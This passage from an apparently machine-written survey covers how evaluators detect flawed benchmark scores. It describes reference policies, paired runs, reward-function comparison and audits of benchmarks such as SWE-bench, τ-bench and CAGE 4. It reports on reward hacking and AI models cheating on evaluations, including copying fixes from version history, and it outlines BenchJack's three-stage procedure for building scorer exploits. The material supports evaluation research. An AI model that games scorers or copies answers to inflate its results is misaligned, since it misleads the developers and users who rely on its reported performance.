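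Matching does not remove the randomness in a policy's own choices. Running the reference twice from the same starts, with different random choices, and computing the gaps between the two sets of runs measures this noise. Those gaps are due to chance, so a gap of the same size between the candidate and the reference is only weak evidence of a real difference.

### An example with four regions

Suppose an airline tests a new customer-service model, the candidate, against last year's model, the reference, whose conversations staff have read and found acceptable. The benchmark scores each conversation from 0 to 100. The evaluator runs 100 pairs of conversations in each of four regions. In every region, the paired score differences have a standard deviation of 30, so their mean, the score gap, has a standard error of 3. Experts then grade every conversation on the same scale, and the example treats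 the gaps in their mean grades as the exact true gaps. All gaps are candidate minus reference.

| Region | Score gap | Pairs with different decisions | True gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | +15 | 46% | −10 | Over-credit |
| Rebooking | +15 | 41% | +15 | False alarm |
| Lost baggage | −12 | 38% | +8 | Under-credit |
| Medical assistance | 0 | 52% | −20 | Fault missed by the score gap |

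A rule that flags any gap larger than two standard errors, or 6 points, selects refunds, rebooking and lost baggage.

In refunds, the candidate promises money that the airline doesn't owe. This satisfies the simulated customers, and the scoring rule counts satisfaction, so the candidate scores 15 points higher than the reference even though its behaviour is 10 points worse. Rebooking has the same score gap, five standard errors above zero, but there the candidate finds better connections, so its higher score is accurate. Statistics on the scores alone would not distinguish these two regions.

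In lost baggage, the candidate asks for a receipt before it pays a claim, and the scoring rule counts the unfinished claim as a failure. An evaluator who looked only for suspiciously high scores would miss this region and might discard a better model. Score inversions favor the candidate in refunds and hurt it in lost baggage.

In medical assistance, the candidate changes the ticket but fails to confirm the wheelchair. The scoring rule checks only the ticket, so the score gap is 0 while the true gap is −20. With a standard error of 3, the 95% interval for the score gap runs from about −6 to +6, and more runs would narrow it around zero without revealing the fault. The behavioural measure gives some warning, since the two models reach different decisions in 52% of the pairs. A second rule could flag regions with a large difference in behaviour but no difference in score. It would select this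 region, but also regions where both decisions are fine, so it requires extra inspection.

The score-gap rule flagged three regions, including two of the three faulty ones, so its precision and detection rate are both two thirds. Another selection rule could change either. If the regions are weighted equally, the candidate leads by 4.5 points in score but trails by 1.75 in real value, so the errors don't cancel out in the overall average.

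### What follows from a flag

For over-credit, the case for inspecting a region rests on three premises:

- the reference behaves acceptably in this region
- the candidate behaves differently there
- the candidate scores higher

Together, the three conditions show that the benchmark gives a higher score for departing from acceptable behaviour. Rebooking satisfies all three, so they aren't enough to establish a fault. The judges who compare the runs must also find that the departure made things worse.

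This gap in the argument matters in practice when the candidate is a newer and better model, because all three premises hold wherever it has really improved. Suppose a benchmark has 100 regions, and the candidate gets over-credit in 5 and earns its higher score in 40. If it clearly outscores the reference in all 45, the evaluator inspects 45 regions to find 5 faults, a precision of 11%. A stronger reference helps because the candidate will really improve on it in fewer regions. When the reference is close to the best possible behaviour, a score far above it is suspicious in itself.

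*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) criticises definitions of reward hacking that, like the one by Laidlaw and colleagues, rely on a single reference policy. If the reference is very good, a policy can do worse than it and still do no harm. A single reference also provides no scale, so such a definition treats a policy that is barely worse the same as one that is much worse. In the airline example, the true gap in the refunds region is −10, but the airline can't tell from that number whether to withdraw the model or just fix the benchmark.

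A second fixed point, alongside the reference policy, gives the comparison a scale. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) scales its results so that the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained directly on the true reward scores 1. To assess harm, the evaluator would also want a point that marks unacceptable behaviour. For example, if the reference policy's real value in refunds is 80 and the airline would withdraw any model below 40, a candidate at 70 has used up a quarter of the 40-point margin.

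The reference itself may behave unacceptably, and the comparison may not reveal it. Developers often select a reference using the same benchmark, or the people who wrote the scoring rule also check the reference's behaviour, so the reference may have faults that the benchmark misses. If last year's model also failed to confirm wheelchairs, the score gap and the difference in behaviour would both be close to zero in medical assistance, and neither rule would flag the failure. If the new model did confirm them but scored lower for taking longer, an evaluator who treated the reference as correct would blame the new model.

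Bakshi and Bose ran into this with their drawer-opening robot, when the person who had labelled the training data checked for mistakes and missed some that a different person caught. A similar remedy here is to add a second reference from another developer, since it is more likely to behave differently where the first one is wrong. Judges who did not write the benchmark are also more likely to notice such errors. They should compare the outcomes of the two runs, because judging the candidate by how closely it resembles the reference assumes that the reference is right.

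### How many checked runs a reference needs

A reference is trusted because someone has checked a limited number of its runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give some evidence on how many checked runs are enough. They studied language-model agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers, and looked for runs in which the agent failed without any error message. Their detector is built only from trusted successful runs. It records the agent's internal activations (the numbers inside the network) at every step of those runs and computes their mean and standard deviation. It then scores a new run by the step furthest from that mean, and raises an alarm if the run is further out than 90% of the trusted ones.

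With 64 trusted runs among 660, this detector had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for a rule that uses only transcript length. Naagarajan and Streif report that calibration stayed stable when they cut the trusted set from 21 runs to 5. The detector also remained useful when about 30% of the calibration runs were unlabelled failures.

A small trusted set made it hard to tell which detection signal was better. With 21 trusted successes, the AUROCs of the internal signal and a signal based on the conversation's text differed by only 0.024, with intervals about 0.2 wide. On a larger set, the internal signal's AUROC was 0.236 higher. Naagarajan and Streif attribute the earlier tie to limited data, but the choice of model to play the customer may also have contributed. When they replaced that model, the text signal's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the internal signal's hardly changed.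 More data did not always produce a gap. On arithmetic problems, the internal signal's AUROC was 0.154 higher for one model with 852 trusted runs and about 0.04 lower for another with 233.

Five runs may be enough to set an alarm threshold, but they are weak evidence that a reference is acceptable in a region. If an evaluator reads 5 randomly chosen runs and finds nothing wrong, the true share of bad runs could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. With 21 clean runs the limit is 13%, and with 100 it is 3%. The check also has to cover each region separately. Naagarajan and Streif found that their reference sets did not transfer cleanly between domains or remain valid when the agent changed.

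Precision falls as failures become rarer, whatever the size of the trusted set. With an alarm threshold that flags 10% of good runs, they report a precision of 0.25 when 5% of runs fail and 0.06 when 1% fail. In 1,000 runs with 50 failures, the detector finds about 32 of the failures and raises 95 false alarms. They recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people review first.

### An audit of a cyber-defence benchmark

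In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) show how paired comparison can expose a fault in a benchmark that researchers already rely on. CAGE Challenge 4 simulates a company network under attack. A team of software agents defends it, and the score subtracts points for work that users lose, services they cannot reach and damage the attacker completes. Researchers compare new defenders with two published ones, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Rice et al. first reproduced both, scoring −191.34 for KEEP (published score −193.68) and −131.34 for H-MARL Expert (published score −129.53). They then ran both on 100 episodes with shared random seeds.

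An agent can defend the network by sending a Restore command, which rebuilds a computer from a clean copy. While an agent is still busy with its previous action, the simulator silently discards any new command. It still deducts one point for a discarded Restore, as it does for one that runs. The documentation's reward tables omit this deduction, and the information the benchmark officially gives a defender does not include whether an agent is busy.

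KEEP and H-MARL avoid the wasted charges because their own code reads the busy signal. Rice and colleagues switched that check off and ran each defender again:

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost per episode without the check | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Source of the loss | Almost entirely charges for Restores sent to busy agents | Entirely those charges |

For H-MARL, the simulator carried out the same actions at every step with and without the check. The network's history was therefore identical in both versions, yet the score differed by 146 points. This CAGE 4 result is the reverse of the airline example, where medical assistance showed a difference in behaviour but not in score. Here the evaluator does not need an expert to say which policy defended the network better, because both defended it equally well.

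Whether the Restore penalty is a fault depends on what the benchmark's makers wanted, since they could reasonably penalise a defender for sending useless commands. But it will mislead a researcher who reads the score as a measure of network defence, because it accounts for 41.4% of KEEP's total loss and 40.3 of the 50.89 points by which H-MARL leads KEEP.

The score also hides good behaviour. The audit includes a defender that follows a fixed hand-written rule. By KEEP's own criterion, 65.2% of the rule's Restores were justified, compared with 45.6% of KEEP's, and the rule recovered more computers. But it scored 332.97 points lower than KEEP when it sent commands without waiting for agents to be idle. When it did wait, the audit could not detect a difference between their scores.

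The shared seeds fixed the simulated network but not the defenders' own random choices. Rice and colleagues estimate that these choices account for 88.9% of the variation in KEEP's results between episodes, with an interval of 71.6% to 99.8%. Two identical copies of a policy differed by up to 14.9 points on the same 100 seeds, while the top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. Matching seeds is therefore of limited use in CAGE 4, and a fair comparison requires running each defender several times with different random choices.

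KEEP and H-MARL are references only because researchers measure new work against them. The audit did not establish that either is an acceptable defender, and by KEEP's own criterion more than half of its Restores were unjustified. Beating them shows progress on the benchmark, but arguing that a higher score reflects worse behaviour would require a defender whose actions security staff had checked.

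### Inferring what training rewarded

A developer who has a model from both before and after training can learn something about what the training rewarded by comparing the two versions' replies. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to reconstruct a reward. It considers reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model against a reward model that was itself trained on people's choices between replies. It starts from the same exp(score/β) formula for the effect of training that Lamparth and colleagues used. Solving that formula for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one, plus a constant for each prompt.

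In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, training raised the share of short, careful answers from 40% to 72%, a factor of 1.8, and cut the share of long, careful answers from 50% to 10%, a factor of 0.2. The ratio of these factors is 9, which corresponds to one point of reward, so the method correctly infers that short answers earned one point more than long ones in training. But short bluffs also rose by a factor of 1.8, from 10% to 18%. The inferred reward is therefore the same for bluffs as for short, careful answers, just as the faulty score was, and nothing in the two models' replies shows that the bluffs are a mistake.

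Computing these ratios directly over all possible replies is impractical, so Beigi and colleagues train a network on sets of replies to the same prompt, one from the trained model and several from the baseline. The network learns to rate the trained model's reply highest. They tested the method on five known reward models, with a version of Llama-2-7B as the baseline. The inferred and actual rewards had a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.89 and agreed on 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons.

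To find faults, the method splits the inferred reward into many small components, each of which responds to a pattern in the text. It then looks for components that make an unusually large contribution on replies already known to exploit the reward. For a reward biased towards length, this picked out 22 components, which were grouped as elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists. Each group is a region of outputs that an evaluator could inspect separately.

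On three kinds of exploit, the suspicious components separated exploiting replies from others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the proxy reward alone. The paper also claims a precision above 90%, but the average precision over all detection rates is only 0.78 to 0.84, so precision can exceed 90% at only some of those rates.

The baseline in this method is the model before training, and nobody has to check its behaviour. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of exploits, which determine what counts as wrong. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits it to exploits that someone has already recognised.

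### Repairing a score with a weak reference

The method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues goes one step further and corrects the reward. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the current proxy reward.
2. Pair its runs with runs of a reference policy.
3. Ask for a preference between the two runs in each pair.
4. Learn a correction to add to the original proxy, and start again.

The learning step tries to leave the reward unchanged for pairs where the original proxy agreed with the preference. If the proxy ranked the worse run higher, the method mainly lowers that run's reward instead of raising the better run's. The repair therefore concentrates on these score inversions between individual runs, where the score misleads.

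The reference policy only has to provide a useful contrast here. In the traffic simulator, a policy that imitates human drivers merges where the proxy-trained policy blocks the ramp, so a preference between two such runs reveals the fault. In further tests, the method matched or beat the alternatives even with a randomly initialised reference, because the information about quality comes from the preferences. Trusting the reference too much can do harm. When the researchers replaced their learning rule with the standard one, the repaired reward wrongly favoured some of the reference's bad actions.

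Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic, epidemic control and insulin dosing, and on a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. Policies trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy in all four. In every environment except traffic, the method was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round. They used three random seeds and simulated the preferences from the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with people who tire or overlook things. In insulin dosing, performance eventually got worse again when training on the repaired reward continued for longer than the repair had allowed for.

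They also prove that once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes noiseless preferences that reflect how far each run falls short of optimal behaviour, and comparisons between all possible pairs of runs. The guarantee is also very weak when the reference is random, since almost any policy is at least that good.

Even a policy's own failures can show where a score will mislead. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots trained with a visual reward, a model that rates their performance from images. Developers usually check that the reward separates successes from failures and that the success rate rises during training. In these experiments, both checks could pass while the robot acted on the wrong object more and more often.

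In most of its failures, the untrained robot made little progress and scored low. Handling the wrong object looked like progress, so it scored above the other attempts, and training reinforced it along with real successes. This effect depends only on how the reward rates the initial policy's runs, so *CriticHack* could predict before training where the problem would grow. The useful region here was a type of failure, and dividing by task would have spread it across many regions.

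### Comparing two reward functions directly

An evaluator who has a trusted reward function can compare the suspect function with it without running any policy. The comparison uses a set of transitions, each made up of a situation, an action and the situation that follows. The obvious measure is the correlation between the two functions' values, but shaping can change this correlation without changing which policy is best. In shaping, which is common, developers add a bonus when the agent gets closer to the goal and subtract it when the agent moves away.

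An earlier method called EPIC removes the effect of shaping before computing the correlation. It does this by evaluating both functions on arbitrary combinations of situations, including impossible ones such as a robot teleporting across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that a learned reward function was not trained on such transitions, so the values it gives them may be meaningless. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to stay close to transitions that can happen. It then converts the correlation ρ into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect opposition.

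They tested both methods on a simulated robot arm with two reward functions, one learned from numerical ratings and the other from preferences between runs. The distances below use transitions from random actions.

| How the reward function learned | EPIC distance from true reward | DARD distance from true reward | True return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical ratings | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
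| Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

A policy trained on the true reward earned 82.4. EPIC rated the preference-based function as closer to the true reward than the other learned function, although training on the preference-based function produced a far worse policy. DARD ranked the two functions correctly.

The order of DARD distances is much more informative than their size. One reward function had a distance of 0.064, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99, but the policy trained on it earned only 40% of the available return. On transitions from a skilled policy, its distance rose to 0.251, a correlation of about 0.87. Agreement between two reward functions therefore depends heavily on where one measures it, and an evaluator could in principle compute the distance separately for each region.

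DARD needs a good model of the environment, and Wulfe and colleagues found it unsuitable where all nearby transitions have almost the same reward. Most importantly, it needs a trusted reward function. Nobody has one for most benchmarks, so evaluators turn to policies whose behaviour people can check.

### Regret search and the weaknesses of a policy

Some methods use reference policies in a very similar way, but they assume the score is right and look for faults in the candidate. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduces MADRID, which searches for game positions where a policy has high *regret*, meaning that it falls far short of what another policy achieves from the same position. The paper applies MADRID to TiZero, a policy that plays simulated football.

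*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes how MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and keeps a separate grid for each of several reference policies. MADRID repeatedly picks a stored starting position, changes it slightly, and estimates the regret by comparing how the reference does against TiZero with how TiZero does against itself. If the new position has higher regret than the one stored in its cell, it replaces the stored one. The grids then map TiZero's weak spots across the pitch.

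In about 90% of the positions that the search produced, a nominally weaker reference outperformed TiZero. MADRID selected these positions for that result, so the figure is not the rate at which TiZero loses to weaker opponents in general. Still, a policy can be worse overall and better in particular situations. Evaluators who choose a reference by its average performance should expect the same variation, which is another reason to check the reference region by region.

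Football players are supposed to score goals, so a low score is evidence that TiZero played badly. But when a benchmark's scoring rule is doubtful, a candidate that scores below the reference may have behaved worse, or it may have behaved better and received too little credit, as in the lost-baggage region of the airline example. A search that maximises the score gap would find both kinds of case, and someone would still have to judge the runs to tell them apart.

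## Reference solutions and empty agents as checks on the scoring rule

Many benchmarks have no trusted policy that an evaluator could run through every region. The evaluator can still test the scoring rule with two simpler controls whose correct scores are already known. A known-good solution, such as the fix a program's own developers wrote, should pass, and a policy that does no real work, such as an agent that ends the conversation without acting, should fail.

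If a good solution fails a task, that suggests the scorer under-credits work on that task, and if an empty agent passes, that suggests it over-credits. An evaluator needs both controls because a scorer that passes everything looks correct when tested only with the good solution, and one that fails everything looks correct when tested only with the empty agent.

### Good answers that fail

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases. One of them, LegalBench, has 96 questions that ask for an amount of tax. Its scorer accepts an answer *p* when |*p*/(*r* + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1, where *r* is the reference amount. If the reference is 0, *p* must lie between 0.09 and 0.11. The correct answer, 0, is outside that range, and no other answer can pass either because the scorer reads only whole numbers. Running the scorer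 on its own answer key would have exposed this fault on the four questions whose answer is 0.

The same test would have missed a much bigger fault. The scorer deletes decimal points before it reads a number, so it turns $259,487.13 into 25,948,713 and rejects it against a reference of $259,487. The key's whole-dollar amounts have no decimal point, so they still pass. An evaluator can find this fault only by submitting a good answer in another format, such as $259,487.00. When Xiao and Cai corrected both faults and rescored the same responses, each of three models went from 8 or 9 accepted answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and GPT6 Luna dropped from first place to last.

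A correct solution can also stop passing after a benchmark's release. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, partly on live websites. One of its checks relied on a page element that the website later removed, so it marked correct actions as wrong. Kang, in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, reports that this underestimated agents' performance by 28 percentage points. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend supplying a program that solves each task, which makes the control easy to repeat.

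### Comparing a patch with the developers' own

In programming benchmarks, a known-good solution can also be used to judge other solutions that pass. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, which OpenAI selected with the help of 93 hired developers. A system writes a patch for each issue, and the benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed in their own fix.

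Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined all 877 passing patches from three systems. They first ran every test file in each project and found 68 patches (7.8%) that broke something. They then used a new method, PatchDiff, to write tests on which a patch and the developers' patch behave differently:

1. Skip any patch whose code is the same as the developers'.
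2. Run the existing tests and record which functions lead to the code that either patch changed. Keep up to ten of the closest ones.
3. Show a language model both patches, one of these functions and the code around it. Ask for tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other.
4. Run each candidate test 20 times under each patch. Keep it if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

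In one issue, SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, rejected ordinary points with an error about imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The developers corrected the check for such coordinates. A system called CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests included no such point, but PatchDiff's did.

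PatchDiff flagged 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. PatchDiff's precision in this sample is therefore between 29% and 95%, depending on how many of the uncertain patches are wrong. Most of the uncertainty comes from vague issue descriptions. In one issue, users could not save a figure to a file. After reloading, one patch left the figure without its drawing canvas while the developers' patch kept the canvas available, and the issue didn't specify which behavior was correct. PatchDiff flagged two of the four correct patches only because the developers' patch contained a change unrelated to the issue.

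The 68 patches that broke existing tests allow a partial check of PatchDiff's detection rate. It flagged 45 of them (66%), so a patch it did not flag may still be wrong.

Wang, Pradel and Liu extrapolate from the sample to all the flagged patches, add the 23 that PatchDiff missed, and estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong. This makes the three systems' success rates about 6.4 points too high on average. A later audit, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), cautions that the extrapolation depends on how representative the 77 patches are. The estimate also counts every uncertain patch as correct, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

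### Human drivers in NAVSIM v2

NAVSIM v2, a benchmark for self-driving planners, uses recorded human driving as its reference solution and applies the control automatically. According to *CLOVER* (2026), the score is a weighted average of measures such as progress and comfort, multiplied by the results of four checks. The checks are no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, and a 0 on any of them makes the whole score 0.

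Before combining these subscores, the benchmark adjusts them using the human driver's subscores in the same scene. According to *PlanWAM* (2026), the planner gets 1 on any subscore where the human scored 0, and otherwise keeps its own score. Suppose the human left the drivable area to get around a stopped lorry. A planner that did the same would score 0 for the scene without this filter, but with it the planner loses nothing for leaving the drivable area.

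The filter treats any check the human fails as a faulty check. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the benchmark's evaluation method, warns that this could hide important failures because human driving is not always a gold standard for safety. The filter also doesn't account for how badly the planner behaved. If the human's wheel went slightly over the edge of the road, a planner that drove along the pavement would also get a 1.

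The filter itself has had faults. The project's changelog, as copied on Gitpedia, records a fix on 29 September 2025 to how the filter handled the combined metrics. *DriveFuture* (2026) labels scores from before a filter fix separately because they aren't directly comparable with later ones.

### Agents that do nothing or copy

τ-bench tests agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers by making changes to a database. The scoring rule compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's replies for certain required strings. Some tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right outcome is an unchanged database.

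Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 6.0% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. A second agent, which prints all the data it can find, passed 9.6% of the retail tasks and 40% of the airline tasks. The required strings appear somewhere in its output, and the scoring rule does not penalise the rest.

On an impossible task, an agent that gives in to the customer and makes the forbidden change deserves a lower score than one that does nothing. But the empty agent never tells the customer that the ticket can't be changed, and it has shown no knowledge of the airline's rules. The scoring rule gives silence the same score as a correct refusal. Requiring the agent to state its refusal would fix this. Where that is impractical, publishing the empty agent's score beside the others would show readers how much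 of a score an agent can get by doing nothing.

An empty agent can still submit answers. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of a change to running software. Each of its 255 scenarios presents a small service, such as a bank ledger, with a record of past calls and responses. The scenario specifies one change to the code or stored data, and the model predicts the responses to 40 future calls. The copying policy, an empty agent for this benchmark, runs those calls on the unchanged service and submits the responses.

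| | All calls predicted exactly | Calls affected by the change |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the unchanged service | 75.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 75.1% | 61.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65.6% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.8% | 58.4% |

The copy outscores every model over all calls because most responses don't depend on the change. Scoring only whether a call succeeds or returns an error would be no better, since always predicting the more common outcome would be right 76.8% of the time. Zhang therefore bases the main score on the 2,476 affected calls. On those, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moves from last place to ahead of Qwen, although their confidence intervals overlap.

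Even the narrower score rewards some copying. In the results above, the models could see the correct responses to earlier calls, and a policy that repeats the latest visible response to the same call gets 19.3% of the affected calls right. When Zhang hid the earlier responses, this policy's score fell to 3.3% and the models' scores fell to between 23.2% and 29.0%. Scoring only the affected calls could also miss models that predict changes where there are none, so CTE-Bench includes companion scenarios in which the change has no effect.

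### Replaying 4,320 archived episodes

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a fault that an empty agent would have exposed immediately. To grade an episode, τ-bench's scoring function resets the database and runs the reference solution to get the expected final state, but it does not restore the agent's database afterwards. This is harmless in τ-bench's own runner, because the function records the agent's final state before the reset and nothing reads the database again.

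Chen's evaluation software, however, scored each episode separately after the session had ended. By then the database held the result of the reference solution, so the function compared the reference with itself. An agent that made no changes and said goodbye therefore passed the database check. The fault came from combining Chen's software with τ-bench's function, so it doesn't imply that scores from τ-bench's own runner are too high.

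Chen could not rerun the 4,320 affected episodes because the provider offered neither fixed random seeds nor permanent model versions. But the archive contained every action the agents had taken, so Chen repeated those actions on a clean database and graded the result. All 33,402 responses from the database tools matched the archived ones character for character. The 137 episodes that had stopped at the step limit and never reached the faulty code all kept their original grades.

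The replay cut the number of episodes that passed the database check from 4,194 to 2,883. Success also requires the agent to tell the customer certain facts. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, with 1,244 episodes changing from success to failure and none changing the other way.

| Model | Original success rate | After replay |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
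| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first to third after the replay. Its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was 0.28 points, well within the margin of error, but it now trailed that model by 8.80 points, with a 95% interval of 1.98 to 15.62. It also trailed Qwen3.8-Max by 7.59 points. The data are not enough to tell which of the top two is better, and Qwen3.8-Flash stayed last. These results cover 30 retail tasks and models from a single provider, so they are weak evidence about which model is better in general. They show that subtracting the same amount from every score would not have corrected the comparison.

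The effect also varied by task, with a median loss of 19.1 points and losses of more than 40 points on nine tasks. Chen tried to apply the same checks to a second benchmark but failed because an outside program could not reconstruct the final state that a correct solution should produce.

### When the reference is wrong

Both controls can miss an error in the reference itself. In RuleArena Tax, models fill in tax forms. The instruction for one line is to subtract one amount from another and enter 0 if the result is negative. The program that produced the reference answers left out the part about entering 0. In one case it carried forward −$1,090, which turned a tax bill of $703 into a refund of $387. Xiao and Cai found that restoring the missing part changes 27 of the 300 reference answers.

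Running the reference program again would not have revealed the error, because it would reproduce the same wrong answers that are in the key. The control works only if the known-good solution and the answer key come from independent sources. After the correction, accepted answers rose from 209 to 224 for Haiku 5.5 and from 195 to 220 for Gemma 4 31B, which reduced the gap between them from 14 answers to 4. Haiku also lost one previously accepted answer, which already had a zero on that line but had matched the old key because its other calculations offset the difference.

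A reference program can also contain errors that cancel each other out. In another benchmark, DeonticBench, a program computes the exemptions for a taxpayer and her dependent father, each worth $2,000. It counts the father twice and leaves out the taxpayer, so it still gets the correct total of $4,000. But anyone who used the program to grade intermediate steps or train a model would carry over both mistakes.

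Sometimes no solution can pass every task. The questions in PolicyGuardBench are about whether an agent's actions broke a policy, and Xiao and Cai found groups of questions with identical text but opposite reference answers. In one test set of 11,545 questions, any system that always gives the same answer to the same text must disagree with at least 61 reference answers. These conflicts don't show that any particular reference answer is wrong, because the questions may leave out facts that distinguished the original cases.

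### When several answers are defensible

A correct reference solution may not be the only acceptable answer. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the written rules that agents must follow in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. One rule allows compensation for a delayed flight "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the booking. Agents took this to mean that a customer who keeps the booking gets no compensation. The reference solution compensates such customers, and on one task all 12 attempts failed.

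Cao found that seven of the 50 airline tasks depend on ambiguities or gaps in the rules. The three models tested lost very different amounts on them:

| Model | Success on the seven tasks | Success on the other 43 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |

Removing the seven tasks increases GPT-5's lead over Kimi from 12.5 to 16.2 points. Cao argues that if these tasks were merely harder, the strongest model should have lost the least. But the evidence is weak, because each model made only 28 attempts on them. Cao also selected the tasks partly because at least one attempt had failed, which automatically lowers their success rates. There is stronger evidence that the tasks are ambiguous, because Cao identified the ambiguity from the rules before looking at any attempts.

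A known-good solution that follows the reference's reading passes these tasks, so the usual control misses the ambiguity. To find it, an evaluator would have to write a second solution that follows another defensible reading and see whether it fails. Clarifying the rule is often the best repair. τ³-bench, the next version, instead revised individual tasks, including all seven of these. It allowed a workaround in one task and forbade it in another, although both depend on the same unclear clause.

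Even the choice between two carefully made references can change a comparison. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) studied a benchmark for finding personal information in text in six languages. Two annotators had independently marked nearly every text, and the published reference was usually identical to one annotator's version. For 2,628 texts, an expert had also made a reference from scratch. The researchers scored each annotator's markings against both references, as if the markings were a system's output.

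| Output | F1 score against published reference | F1 score against expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 |

Annotator A leads by 2.83 points under one reference, but the two annotators are practically level under the other. Much of the disagreement is about boundaries, such as whether a title is part of a person's name. When the annotators disagreed and nobody reviewed the case, the process kept A's version 98.7% of the time, so the published reference was partly a copy of A's output, which it was used to score. The outputs here came from people, so the experiment does not show how far a model's score would move. But anyone who keeps the original annotations can run the same test on a model's output without new labelling.

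### What a pass or a failure proves

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Good solution fails | The solution, the task's set-up and the scoring rule cannot all be right | Which of them is wrong |
| Good solution passes | The scoring rule accepts at least one answer believed to be right | Whether it rejects other right answers or accepts wrong ones |
| Empty agent passes | A pass on this task does not require the work it is supposed to measure | Whether the systems being compared passed without doing the work |
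| Empty agent fails | The scoring rule rejects this way of doing nothing | Whether it rejects work that is incomplete or wrong |

A scoring rule that fails an empty agent can still accept wrong or incomplete answers. In TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, one task asks an agent to tell each manager the total cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. An empty agent would fail because the scorer looks for the totals. But Xiao and Cai found that replies with the right totals got full marks even when they left out the budget decision or reversed it. Similarly, a scheduling task in WorkArena++ allows at most one hour between consecutive requests, but its scorer accepts gaps of up to 24 hours.

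Xiao and Cai wrote these test cases themselves, so the cases don't show how often real agents benefit from such gaps. Their approach suggests a more demanding control, in which evaluators take a good solution, break one requirement at a time and check that each broken version fails.

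## Searching for exploits and reading transcripts

A benchmark can be easy to exploit even if no system has exploited it. Evaluators can attack the scoring rule themselves to find out whether a system could get a high score without doing the intended work. To find out whether a particular system got its score that way, they need evidence of what it did, which usually means reading *transcripts*, the logs of an agent's messages, actions and results.

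How easily a benchmark can be exploited may differ greatly from how often models exploit it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an exploit that passes nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified without fixing anything. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its own logs for the same benchmark, it found that models had succeeded by cheating in about 0.3% of them, which they treat as a lower bound. Other models have relied on shortcuts far more. Wang and colleagues cite a report that IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4%, got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' version history. Counting those answers as failures would cut its score to about 61%.

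### Attacking a benchmark before anyone uses it

The exploit for SWE-bench Verified came from BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. Read the benchmark's code and map how it runs tasks, how it scores them, and where the tested agent's output reaches the scorer.
2. Look for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers left within the agent's reach or a scorer that trusts results the agent can alter.
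3. Write an exploit, run it, and keep revising it to raise the benchmark's reported score without doing the tasks.

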